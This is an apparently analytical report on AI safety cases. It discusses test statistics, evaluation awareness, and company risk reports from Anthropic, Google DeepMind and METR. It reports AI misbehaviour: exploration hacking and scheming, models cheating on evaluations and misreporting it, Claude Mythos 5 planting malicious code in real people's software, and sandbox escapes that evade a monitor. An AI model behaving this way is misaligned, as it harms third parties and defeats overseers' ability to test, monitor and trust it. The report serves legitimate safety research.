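The first is that the agent has become good at debating. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. The developer would then see only how well the model chose to debate. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) lists preventing exploration hacking among the problems that AISI's alignment team is working on.

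Next, good debating has to imply that the agent is mostly honest. This fails if a dishonest debater can win. Debate researchers worry about obfuscated arguments, in which a debater hides an error in a long chain of reasoning. The opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the error, so the argument still looks plausible to the judge. A judge with a consistent bias could also reward an answer for being flattering or familiar.

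The agent must then stay about as honest during deployment as it was in training, and for this the sketch relies on continuing to train it while it works. That should help with gradual drift, because later training can correct errors that show up in earlier work. It would help less with a sudden change in behaviour that caused serious harm before the next round of training.

Finally, the deployment has to tolerate some errors, because the argument shows only that the agent is mostly honest. If an agent makes 100,000 research claims a year and lies in one of every 1,000, it tells 100 lies. A company that repeats its important experiments might catch the lies that matter. But the same rate would be far too high for an agent that could cause a catastrophe in a single step.

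Buhl and co-authors do not present the argument as complete. They identify open research problems that, if solved, could make it compelling. The argument also needs all four claims to be true. If a reviewer were 80% confident in each claim, and the doubts were independent, the reviewer's confidence in all four together would be only about 41%.

The sketch weakens Westover's claim a little, because researchers have some idea, in theory, of what a compelling case could look like for one kind of agent in one forgiving setting. But the theory has acknowledged gaps, so a company that had to decide this year could not rely on it.

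### Whether the attempt is pointless

An engineer who cannot finish a safety case still learns where the argument fails. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk (2026)* shows what an unfinished analysis can produce. It applies three safety methods from other industries to an AI coding agent working inside a frontier company. It follows each method as far as public information allows, records the dangerous scenarios found by that point, and specifies what a company would have to disclose for the analysis to continue.

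Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI found no public record of who holds the power to pause or restrict a model, although published safety frameworks mention that power. They also found that one named role can approve a model for temporary use before an audit ends, but no named role can withdraw that approval. At Anthropic, people read about 30 summaries of the coding agents' activity a week, and a warning may arrive after the company has adopted the code.

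The researchers also found problems that could arise even if every part of the system worked as designed. An agent submits its code with its own explanation of it, and human reviewers tend to accept the explanation. Over months, the agent's code and tests become the standard reviewers use to judge new work, so if the agent consistently misses some kind of error, the tests that should catch it may miss it too.

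None of this required a solution to alignment, and a company could act on much of it immediately by naming the people responsible. This refutes the claim that such work is pointless. However, the researchers were looking for hazards and did not have to argue that the agent was safe, so their results support Leveson's approach at least as much as safety cases.

A safety case adds something to a list of hazards when the missing part is an inference. The list may include "the model behaves well only in tests", but someone writing a safety case has to connect the test results to a top claim and will find that no argument links them. Researchers can then work on that argument. Pfau explains that AISI's alignment team uses safety cases this way, dividing a broad claim into smaller problems that people can study in parallel, some with mathematical proofs and others with experiments. According to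 *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Lucas Teixeira and colleagues see a similar benefit in giving basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers a shared object to work on.

The same article quotes a more specific objection from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. He thinks that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 framework for AI safety cases, has found that setting out his claims has the opposite effect on him. He has often discovered that his intuitions were wrong by asking himself what he was assuming and how confident he was in it.

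Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the writer's instructions. Someone told to find out how large the risk is can report an unacceptable answer and still have done the job, but someone told to produce the safety case for a launch has failed if it isn't ready by launch day. Greenblatt prefers ordinary risk analysis whenever a company would probably proceed even without a safety case. He is also wary of tests that a company would cite if the results were reassuring but that wouldn't change anyone's plans if they were alarming.

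### Whether the writers will produce an unsound "yes"

Westover predicts that safety cases will fail to stop dangerous deployments because the arguments will be hard to judge and the pressure to keep going will be heavy. Westover expects companies to carry on as before, but with their safety cases approved. The Nimrod safety case is a precedent, since it left the fatal hazard unresolved and the customer signed that hazard off as tolerable.

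Defenders of safety cases reply that the burden of proof lies with the developer. Buhl and colleagues expect the developer to explain why a system is safe enough. If nobody can write a sound case for a dangerous model, reviewers continue to presume it unsafe and the company is not allowed to deploy it. On this view, the objection is a reason to require safety cases, because an honest attempt to write one for such a model would fail and deployment would be refused.

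The objectors accept the logic but doubt that companies will follow it. Anthropic's stated position is an example of the burden lying elsewhere. Lifland quotes Amodei as saying that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable", and that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Under a safety case, a company would have to stop because it had failed to show that its model was safe. Under Amodei's condition, it can continue until it becomes convinced that no company could build a safe one.

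OpenAI's release of Astra suggests that people do not always give a company the answer it would like. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the researchers who ran Astra's safety tests told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The testers were not writing a safety case, so this does not show what people writing one would have concluded. It does show that a company can release a model after being told honestly that its safety is unknown, without needing an unsound case that it is safe.

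The prediction is therefore plausible, but it depends on arrangements that a company or government could change, such as who employs the writers and what happens if they say no.

### Greenblatt's forecast

In January 2025, Greenblatt separately considered whether companies would manage to produce "high-assurance" safety cases in the time available. Such a case would show that a company's AI systems are very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. As a rough standard, he suggested a total risk of less than 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He put the chance that frontier companies would meet this standard at less than 20% if, within four years, they built AI that surpassed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He also thought that no company was likely to unilaterally hold back such a system merely because it lacked a safety case.

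Westover says that nobody knows how to write the argument. Greenblatt allowed that somebody might work it out eventually, but he expected powerful AI to arrive first, for two main reasons.

Security is one obstacle, since safeguards don't restrain a stolen model. Greenblatt thought a high-assurance case would require protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and that no company was likely to achieve this in four years.

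The other is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own. Greenblatt gave about a 15% chance that the evidence from the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models would all be favourable. Even then, he might still put the probability of scheming at around 3%. To get from 3% to the 0.25% limit, a company would need to reduce the risk by a further factor of 12. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that safeguards could not reduce it even tenfold, to 0.3%, without making the company hopelessly uncompetitive.

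Greenblatt estimated how much AI systems could speed up the safety research. On optimistic assumptions, a company might have one year with AI that made research three times as fast and another with AI that made it ten times as fast. After losing about half the benefit to delays and other difficulties, it would gain the equivalent of roughly six years of work. But about five of those years would come from the faster systems, and the company would first need good reason to believe that those systems were not sabotaging the research.

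Greenblatt thought that a relatively careful company might reduce total danger by staying at the frontier, where its AI could help limit the risks created by less careful rivals, so he did not conclude that responsible companies should stop. A safety case for a risk of 5% would also be more achievable than one for 0.25%, although he thought it would probably require the same level of security.

Greenblatt's four-year window has about two years left, and most of what has happened since fits his forecast. He expected companies to delay only briefly for safety reasons, and OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary on Anthropic's recent announcements, reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months, and Amodei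 said the company had probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result. These delays set the companies back, but Greenblatt thought that waiting for a high-assurance case would take many years. Outsiders also cannot verify the pretraining delay, because Anthropic set the original date and alone decides when it is ready to start.

Competition has also affected written policies as he expected. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

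In 2025, Greenblatt could say that few companies had publicly suggested it might ever be good to slow down, and he took this as evidence that coordination was unlikely. That description is less accurate now that Anthropic wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. This makes a coordinated slowdown easier to imagine, but a company could complete a fixed waiting period without showing that its model was safe.

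The technical obstacles remain. Anthropic delayed its training run partly to protect its model weights better, which suggests that it did not consider its existing security good enough for the next model. Evidence against scheming has also become harder to collect. Rodriguez reports that Astra identified about half of its safety tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Greenblatt's estimate of 3% assumed that evidence from a model's behaviour would be reassuring, but good behaviour offers a developer little reassurance if the model can detect that it is being watched.

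## How much confidence test results can give

The York researchers, the AI companies and Westover first disagree about whether anything a developer can measure today would support the claim that a dangerous model poses no unacceptable risk. Most such measurements come from tests, and simple statistics limit what even a perfect test record can prove.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer puts a model through *n* independent trials and it never fails. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer can reject, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make the record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of approximately

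*p* = 3/*n*.

To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million it needs about 3 million, or 4.7 million if the model fails once.

Asking a model 3 million short questions is practical, but a single task for an AI agent may take hours. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which a model must take control of the research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to do this, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000. Three million would cost about $500 million and take more than 5,000 years of running time, although many could run at once.

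Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that all 12 of AISI's attempts with this model succeeded. This gives 95% confidence that the model can solve this network at least 78% of the time. Showing that a model won't do something can take far more trials than showing that it can, and even thousands may not be enough.

The developer also has to convert a failure rate per task into a risk per year. If employees give a model 10,000 tasks a day, a rate of one in a million per task allows between three and four failures a year. Most failures would not be catastrophes. But if every failure were, showing that the model met the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, one in ten million per year, would take about 110 trillion trials without a failure.

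### Trials that are not independent

The rule of 3/*n* assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the situations the model will meet in use, which is seldom true of real tests. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, measured how often models cheat on tasks, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 would be 4%, so 0.8% implies repeated runs of the same scenarios. Repetition measures how consistently the model behaves in those 25 scenarios but provides little evidence about others. If 5% of ordinary work involved a kind of situation that provokes cheating, 25 scenarios drawn at random from that work would have a 28% chance of including no such situation.

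In the extreme case, every repeat of a scenario ends the same way, so running 30 scenarios 100 times each gives a developer only 30 independent trials rather than 3,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10% instead of 0.1%.

The mix of situations in a test matters as much as their number. Someone looking for a jailbreak does not pick prompts at random, and employees and customers give a model different work. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot test a model in every situation, so it combines fixed tests with observation of real use. Observation also has gaps, because monitors miss some misbehaviour and a safeguard that blocks an action hides what the model would have done next.

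To make tests more realistic, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. For tasks that involve tools, a second language model simulates the tools' responses. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the setting is artificial.

OpenAI also uses auditor agents, AI systems that repeatedly alter a task to find a version that makes the model misbehave. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. OpenAI intends the audits to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases. The audits are good for finding failures, but one that finds none does not provide a failure rate, because the auditor did not choose its cases at random. The developer would need a separate argument that the auditor is at least as likely to find a failure as real use is to trigger one.

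### The limit for ordinary software

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. Some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability of less than one in a billion per hour. This requirement prompted Littlewood and Strigini's classic analysis, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011).

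They worked out what an observer should believe after watching a program run without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the program has run for *t*₀ hours, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has survived 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. An observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to conclude that it has an even chance of surviving another billion. The observer can reach high confidence sooner only by starting with strong grounds for it, such as knowledge of the design or experience with similar programs.

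*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises that such reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing. The calculation understates the difficulty for AI developers, because it assumes that the program does not change and that the test conditions match those in use.

### How doubt adds up across a case

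Test results support the other claims in a safety case, and each of those claims adds some doubt of its own. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the total doubt for a small part of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues.

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. Its users first check that the argument is logically sound and search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Only then do they assign probabilities to the claims. To obtain those probabilities, Barrett and colleagues propose adapting the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes forecasts, by replacing the experts with language models. Other people can then repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning. The estimates can still be wrong, and models trained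 on similar data may all be wrong in the same direction.

The part they examined supports the claim that a company would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline. It rests on three claims, to which Barrett and colleagues gave made-up levels of confidence:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day (60%).
- Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection (90%).
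- The company takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false (80%).

If the three claims are independent, the confidence that all are true is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43%. The argument also needs four supporting claims, for example that these three together are enough. Including them lowers the confidence to 20%.

A more cautious method adds up the chances that each claim is false. The three claims contribute 40, 10 and 20 percentage points, and the supporting claims take the total past 100, so the method's lower bound on confidence is zero. Barrett and colleagues write that this method also assumes the claims are independent, but the bound holds even if they aren't, because the chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances.

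A reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of this fragment's seven parts to be 95% confident in the whole fragment. A complete safety case has many more parts.

The exercise ran into several difficulties. A more thorough argument scores worse because every extra claim adds doubt. Assurance 2.0 lets people adjust the result by hand, but the adjustment is subjective. The claims are also probably not independent, since one team with one budget may do the monitoring, revising and shutting down. The hardest problem was unknown kinds of attack. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from any remaining doubt, but nobody can estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has imagined.

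Barrett and colleagues concluded that credible numbers are very hard to get but that trying to get them improves a safety case, partly by showing which defeaters to investigate first. Their result applies to arguments in which every claim has to be true. They left open the possibility that confidence could be higher where several different arguments support the same claim.

They also separate confidence in an argument from the risk stated in its conclusion, comparing the first to a weather forecaster's track record. When the potential harm is catastrophic, this distinction can affect the risk estimate more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose a safety case puts the risk at one in ten million a year, reviewers are 95% confident in the argument, and the true risk is one in 100 if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then about 5% of 1%, or one in 2,000, which is 5,000 times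 the stated figure. Refining the estimate of one in ten million would barely change the overall risk.

### When layers fail together

Clymer and colleagues recommend redundancy, which could mean that a developer does not need to be nearly certain of each part. If three monitors each miss one attack in 100, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a million gets past all three.

Now suppose that nine attacks in ten are easy and no monitor ever misses them, while each monitor misses one in ten of the rest. Each monitor still misses one attack in 100 overall, but one in 10,000 now gets past all three, which is 100 times as many as before. This happens because the same attacks are hard for all three monitors, even though no monitor's mistake causes another's. An attacker who knew which attacks were hard would use only those, and one attempt in 1,000 would get past all three.

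Engineers have tried to make failures independent by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that this makes a system somewhat more reliable than a single version, but no agreement about how much. Adding an AI monitor may improve reliability less, especially when a company builds the monitor and the agent from the same model. The developer can avoid assuming independence by testing all the layers together, but it would again need 3 million trials without a failure to show that their joint failure rate is below one in a million.

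### Tests that miss what a model can do

An inability argument needs an upper limit on a model's ability, but a test score gives only a lower limit, because a better tester might have drawn out better performance.

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt, and Engadget reports that AISI believes the model's abilities probably go further. The test was in some ways easier than a real attack. Help Net Security notes that nobody was defending the network and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

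A test can underestimate a model's ability if it limits how many tokens, the fragments of text that models process, the model can use. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI's tests in May limited each task to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. The May limit would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through, and the developer might have wrongly concluded that the model could not break into the network. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed Zero Energy every time, which shows that it could not do the task with the tools and budget it had. Better software or a human guide might have changed the result.

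Overstating a model's capabilities does less harm to an inability argument than understating them. AISI ran five models through 475 tests each, and Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers or probing the evaluation software. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, which would not falsely reassure a developer who relies on a low score. But it weakens a trustworthiness argument, as does AISI's finding that, when asked, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

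### Tests that the model recognises

Every calculation so far assumes that the model, like a lift or a braking system, behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. A model with evaluation awareness may recognise a test and behave differently.

AISI examined evaluation awareness in December 2026 as part of *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to an account on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure does not show that the model was convinced it was being evaluated, or that it changed its behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of evaluation awareness in the model than in its predecessor.

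Passing a set of tests is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would recognise the tests. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a safe model would certainly pass. If a dangerous model wouldn't recognise the tests and would pass only 1% of the time, the reviewer should lower that estimate to about 0.1% after a pass. If it would recognise them and pass 90% of the time, the reviewer should lower the estimate only to about 9%. Adding more tests that the model also recognises would hardly help.

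#### Which way the error runs

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Its experiments suggest that this is partly due to what a model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that believes it is in a hacking exercise may treat a warning as part of the puzzle.

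Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Such tests can therefore help a developer choose the safer of two models even when they give the wrong failure rate for both, but the developer needs an accurate rate to support a top-level claim that the risk is acceptable.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people uninvolved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. They found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers count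 bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think nothing is real.

#### Two sandbox tests of the same model

In November 2026, Anthropic reported results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

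| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be chance, because the margin of error with 1,800 independent scenarios is about 0.8 percentage points either way. Mythos 5.2 still crossed the boundary in more than 50 scenarios, but Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, so they do not give a rate for ordinary work.

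The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. A safety case could rely on the improvement if it came from better training, but not if the models behaved better because they noticed the tests. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that even before their release, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about which explanation applied to models newer than Mythos 5.

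AISI's own sandbox experiment tested whether a model that tries to escape can do so unnoticed. Researchers had a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, try to break out while a monitor checked its actions but not its reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

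The 45% rate of undetected escape in the weakest sandbox excludes episodes in which the model refused to try, which 凤凰网 reports were 64% of all episodes. If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16% of all episodes in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. AISI excluded refusals, which suits a safeguards argument because such an argument has to hold even if the model is trying to escape.

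Multiplying Anthropic's 3.1% by AISI's 45% would not give a meaningful estimate of how often the model would escape unnoticed, because the two groups used different tasks, different sandboxes and versions of the model with different safeguards. To get that estimate, a developer would have to measure both rates in the environment where it planned to use the model.

### What interpretability adds

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations instead of relying on what it does or writes. Their work matters more as written reasoning becomes less informative. AISI found that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

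Anthropic now uses interpretability to look for unspoken evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure used for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect awareness of a test with a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

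The 43% doesn't contradict AISI's 96%, which comes from a different test and counts episodes in which the model only considered the possibility that it was being tested. The 43% is in one respect more worrying, because it concerns awareness that affected what the model did. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reviewer cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness. The reviewer also cannot simply discard the 43%, because that could remove the most serious scenarios, which may be the easiest for the model to recognise as tests.

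The missing experiment would suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested, run the same scenario again and compare the two results. This would provide a control condition. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that AISI researchers complained in 2025 that many tests for scheming lacked one. The developer would still need reason to believe that it had suppressed the right signal without disturbing anything else.

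For now, interpretability gives a safety case a way to check one defeater, by revealing when a good test result deserves less weight than it seemed to. It cannot yet show that a model has no dangerous tendencies, because even if a tool finds nothing, it may have been applied in the wrong place.

### Whether judgement can fill the gap

Defenders of safety cases can reply that no industry proves its systems safe by testing alone. *Design for Validation* recounts that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority approved the Airbus A320 airliner, which depends on flight-critical software, even though its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify that software. The comparison with aerospace that Feakins and colleagues make also supports this reply. Defenders might argue that if qualitative judgement is good enough for an airliner, an AI company should not have to run 3 million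 trials.

The reply is correct that testing need not provide all the confidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, judgement is indispensable because an observer who starts with no knowledge can never watch for long enough to support the top claim. But judgement then has to contribute a great deal. If tests can establish a failure rate of one in 1,000 and the top claim requires one in a million, other knowledge has to justify the remaining factor of 1,000.

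In aviation, that knowledge comes from a detailed specification, well-understood components and long experience with similar aircraft. Lee and colleagues give two reasons why AI developers have less of it. Traditional safety cases rely on a component giving the same output for the same input, which a language model may not do. A language model also learns from a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and its developers discover what it can do only after training.

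Expert judgement about frontier models also has a poor recent record. The people who expected Zero Energy to last through 2026 had built it, with help from a specialist security company, and had been testing models' hacking abilities for years. They underestimated a model, which is the dangerous kind of error for an inability argument.

Judgement is easier to justify when the claim is modest, as with the theorem-proving model on an isolated machine. If a failure would be visible and reversible, engineers can also start with a small deployment and learn from what goes wrong. But when a highly capable model has broad access to a company's systems, one failure might be irreversible. Nearly all the confidence would then have to come from judgement, and developers do not yet understand enough to justify it.

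## What the published risk arguments have shown so far

The risk arguments that companies have published show how much of the companies' confidence comes from tests and how much from judgement. Google DeepMind published the simplest one in 2025. Anthropic has since published a series of longer ones, and the evaluation organisation METR has reviewed at least part of each.

### Google DeepMind's inability argument

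In May 2025, Mary Phuong and other researchers at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They wanted to show that a model could not do severe harm by scheming, that is, by secretly pursuing goals of its own. In simplified form, the argument looks like this:

- Top claim: the model cannot cause severe harm through scheming when people use it.
  - Argument: it would need both stealth, meaning the ability to get round oversight, and situational awareness, meaning the ability to reason about itself and its surroundings.
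  - Claim: the model does not have these abilities to the necessary degree.
    - Argument: the tests are easier than real scheming, so a model that fails them would also fail in reality.
    - Evidence: the model's results on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

Phuong and her co-authors found that none of the frontier models they tested showed a concerning level of stealth or situational awareness. They concluded that a model that fails these tests is "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. Passing would not show that a model schemes, but its developer would need a different argument that it is safe.

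A model could also fail on purpose, but doing that convincingly would take stealth and situational awareness. The worry is therefore small for a model that is clearly weak in other ways.

The 2025 argument may well have been right about the models it covered, but it does not carry over to their successors. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro succeeded almost every time on three of the situational-awareness tests, which no earlier model had solved consistently, but was inconsistent on the others. Models went much further in 2026, when OpenAI's models passed each other messages before the Hugging Face attack and Claude Mythos 5.2 often escaped AISI's weakest sandbox unnoticed. No developer could now claim that models like these lack stealth.

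### Anthropic's 2025 pilot

Anthropic's first attempt, in October 2025, dealt with a model that was already too capable for such a simple argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4, acting on its own, might sabotage people's work in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

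*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by Bowman (2025), describes Anthropic's 60-page report on Opus 4, which covers nine representative routes to catastrophe. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Bowman thought that models of the time could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. He also found the usual division into arguments from capability, alignment and control inadequate for them. Opus 4 was capable of some kinds of sabotage and was not provably well behaved, and the monitoring around it had gaps, so Anthropic had to combine partial reasons of several kinds.

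The pilot was more reassuring about harm that takes many actions than about harm from a single action. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each bad action, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one step of a 50-step plan, but only a 5% chance of catching a one-step plan.

No decision depended on the pilot risk report on Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) had determined that the model was below the capability threshold at which its policy would require such a report, and presented the document as practice. The report covered evidence only up to August 20, about three months after the model went on sale.

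METR and a team inside Anthropic both reviewed the pilot. They accepted its estimate of the risk but had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it warned that the process would not withstand a developer who tried to game it.

### The reports of February 2026

By the time of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, the argument had come to centre on the model's trustworthiness. The report opens with three reasons to expect the model to behave well: earlier models had not turned out to have dangerous hidden goals, training gave the model little incentive to acquire them, and researchers who tried to build subtly misaligned models had found it difficult.

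Anthropic then presents its alignment assessment, a broad set of tests and audits of the model's behaviour, which found no coherent dangerous goals. Anthropic also considers whether the assessment might have been contaminated, because if a company uses a test to guide training, the model may learn to pass the test without acquiring the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

Anthropic uses inability only to support the assessment, arguing that the model could not have undermined the assessment, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks. This is a much narrower use of inability than Google DeepMind's, because Anthropic's argument can hold even if the model is capable of harm, as long as it cannot fool the people checking it.

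METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment. Besides what Anthropic supplied, METR relied on its own measurement of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, and on preliminary results from tests it had not released.

Later that month, Anthropic published a wider risk report, in which it also assessed whether its models might cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). It judged this risk to be very low, based partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model.

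In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The reviewers wrote that they would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if they had seen only the report. They accepted it because their own tests, and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field, suggested that the model could not do it.

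They also found a gap in the reasoning. Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated its research, but AI could speed the research up considerably long before then.

Anthropic revised its text in response to this review, as it had after METR's review of the sabotage report. Both times, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions and advised people to read the review of the original. Readers can therefore see which weaknesses Anthropic found itself and which it corrected only after someone pointed them out.

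### The August 2026 argument in full

The 186-page report of August 14 describes the situation as of July 15. Its misalignment section mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a stronger model that Anthropic was using internally. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic has to consider several ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. The model could do deliberately poor safety research, hide backdoors in code, corrupt the data that trains its successors, or copy itself to computers outside the company. Anthropic's February report also lists sabotage of research at other AI developers and of decisions inside major governments.

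The August argument distinguishes misalignment that Anthropic knows about from misalignment it may have missed. It divides the second kind into "pervasive" misalignment, which would affect the model's behaviour everywhere, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations. With the type of reason added in brackets, the eight claims by which Anthropic supports its conclusion are:

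- Top claim: the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings is low.
  - Claim 1 (inability): the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
  - Claim 2 (trustworthiness): the expected harm from known misalignment is low.
  - Claim 3 (trustworthiness): unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
    - Evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how these models were trained, and the alignment assessment.
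  - Claim 4 (trustworthiness): the expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low.
  - Claim 5 (safeguards): Anthropic's protections are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
  - Claim 6 (safeguards): they are somewhat likely to prevent one from pervasive misalignment.
  - Claim 7 (judgement): Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.
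  - Claim 8 (mixed): the risk from misalignment that somebody has deliberately engineered is low.

#### How the claims support each other

Claim 3 matters most because, under Claim 6, the safeguards might well fail against a pervasively misaligned model. The remaining risk depends on what probabilities "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" stand for. If they mean 2% and 60%, and a pervasively misaligned model would cause a catastrophe unless stopped, the risk is 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. That is eight times the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. If they mean 0.1% and 75% instead, the risk is 0.025%, a quarter of that limit.

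No single piece of evidence for Claim 3 is as strong as the claim. Anthropic judges that experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make pervasive misalignment "unlikely", while the experiments and the review of training each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic argues that the four together make it "very unlikely".

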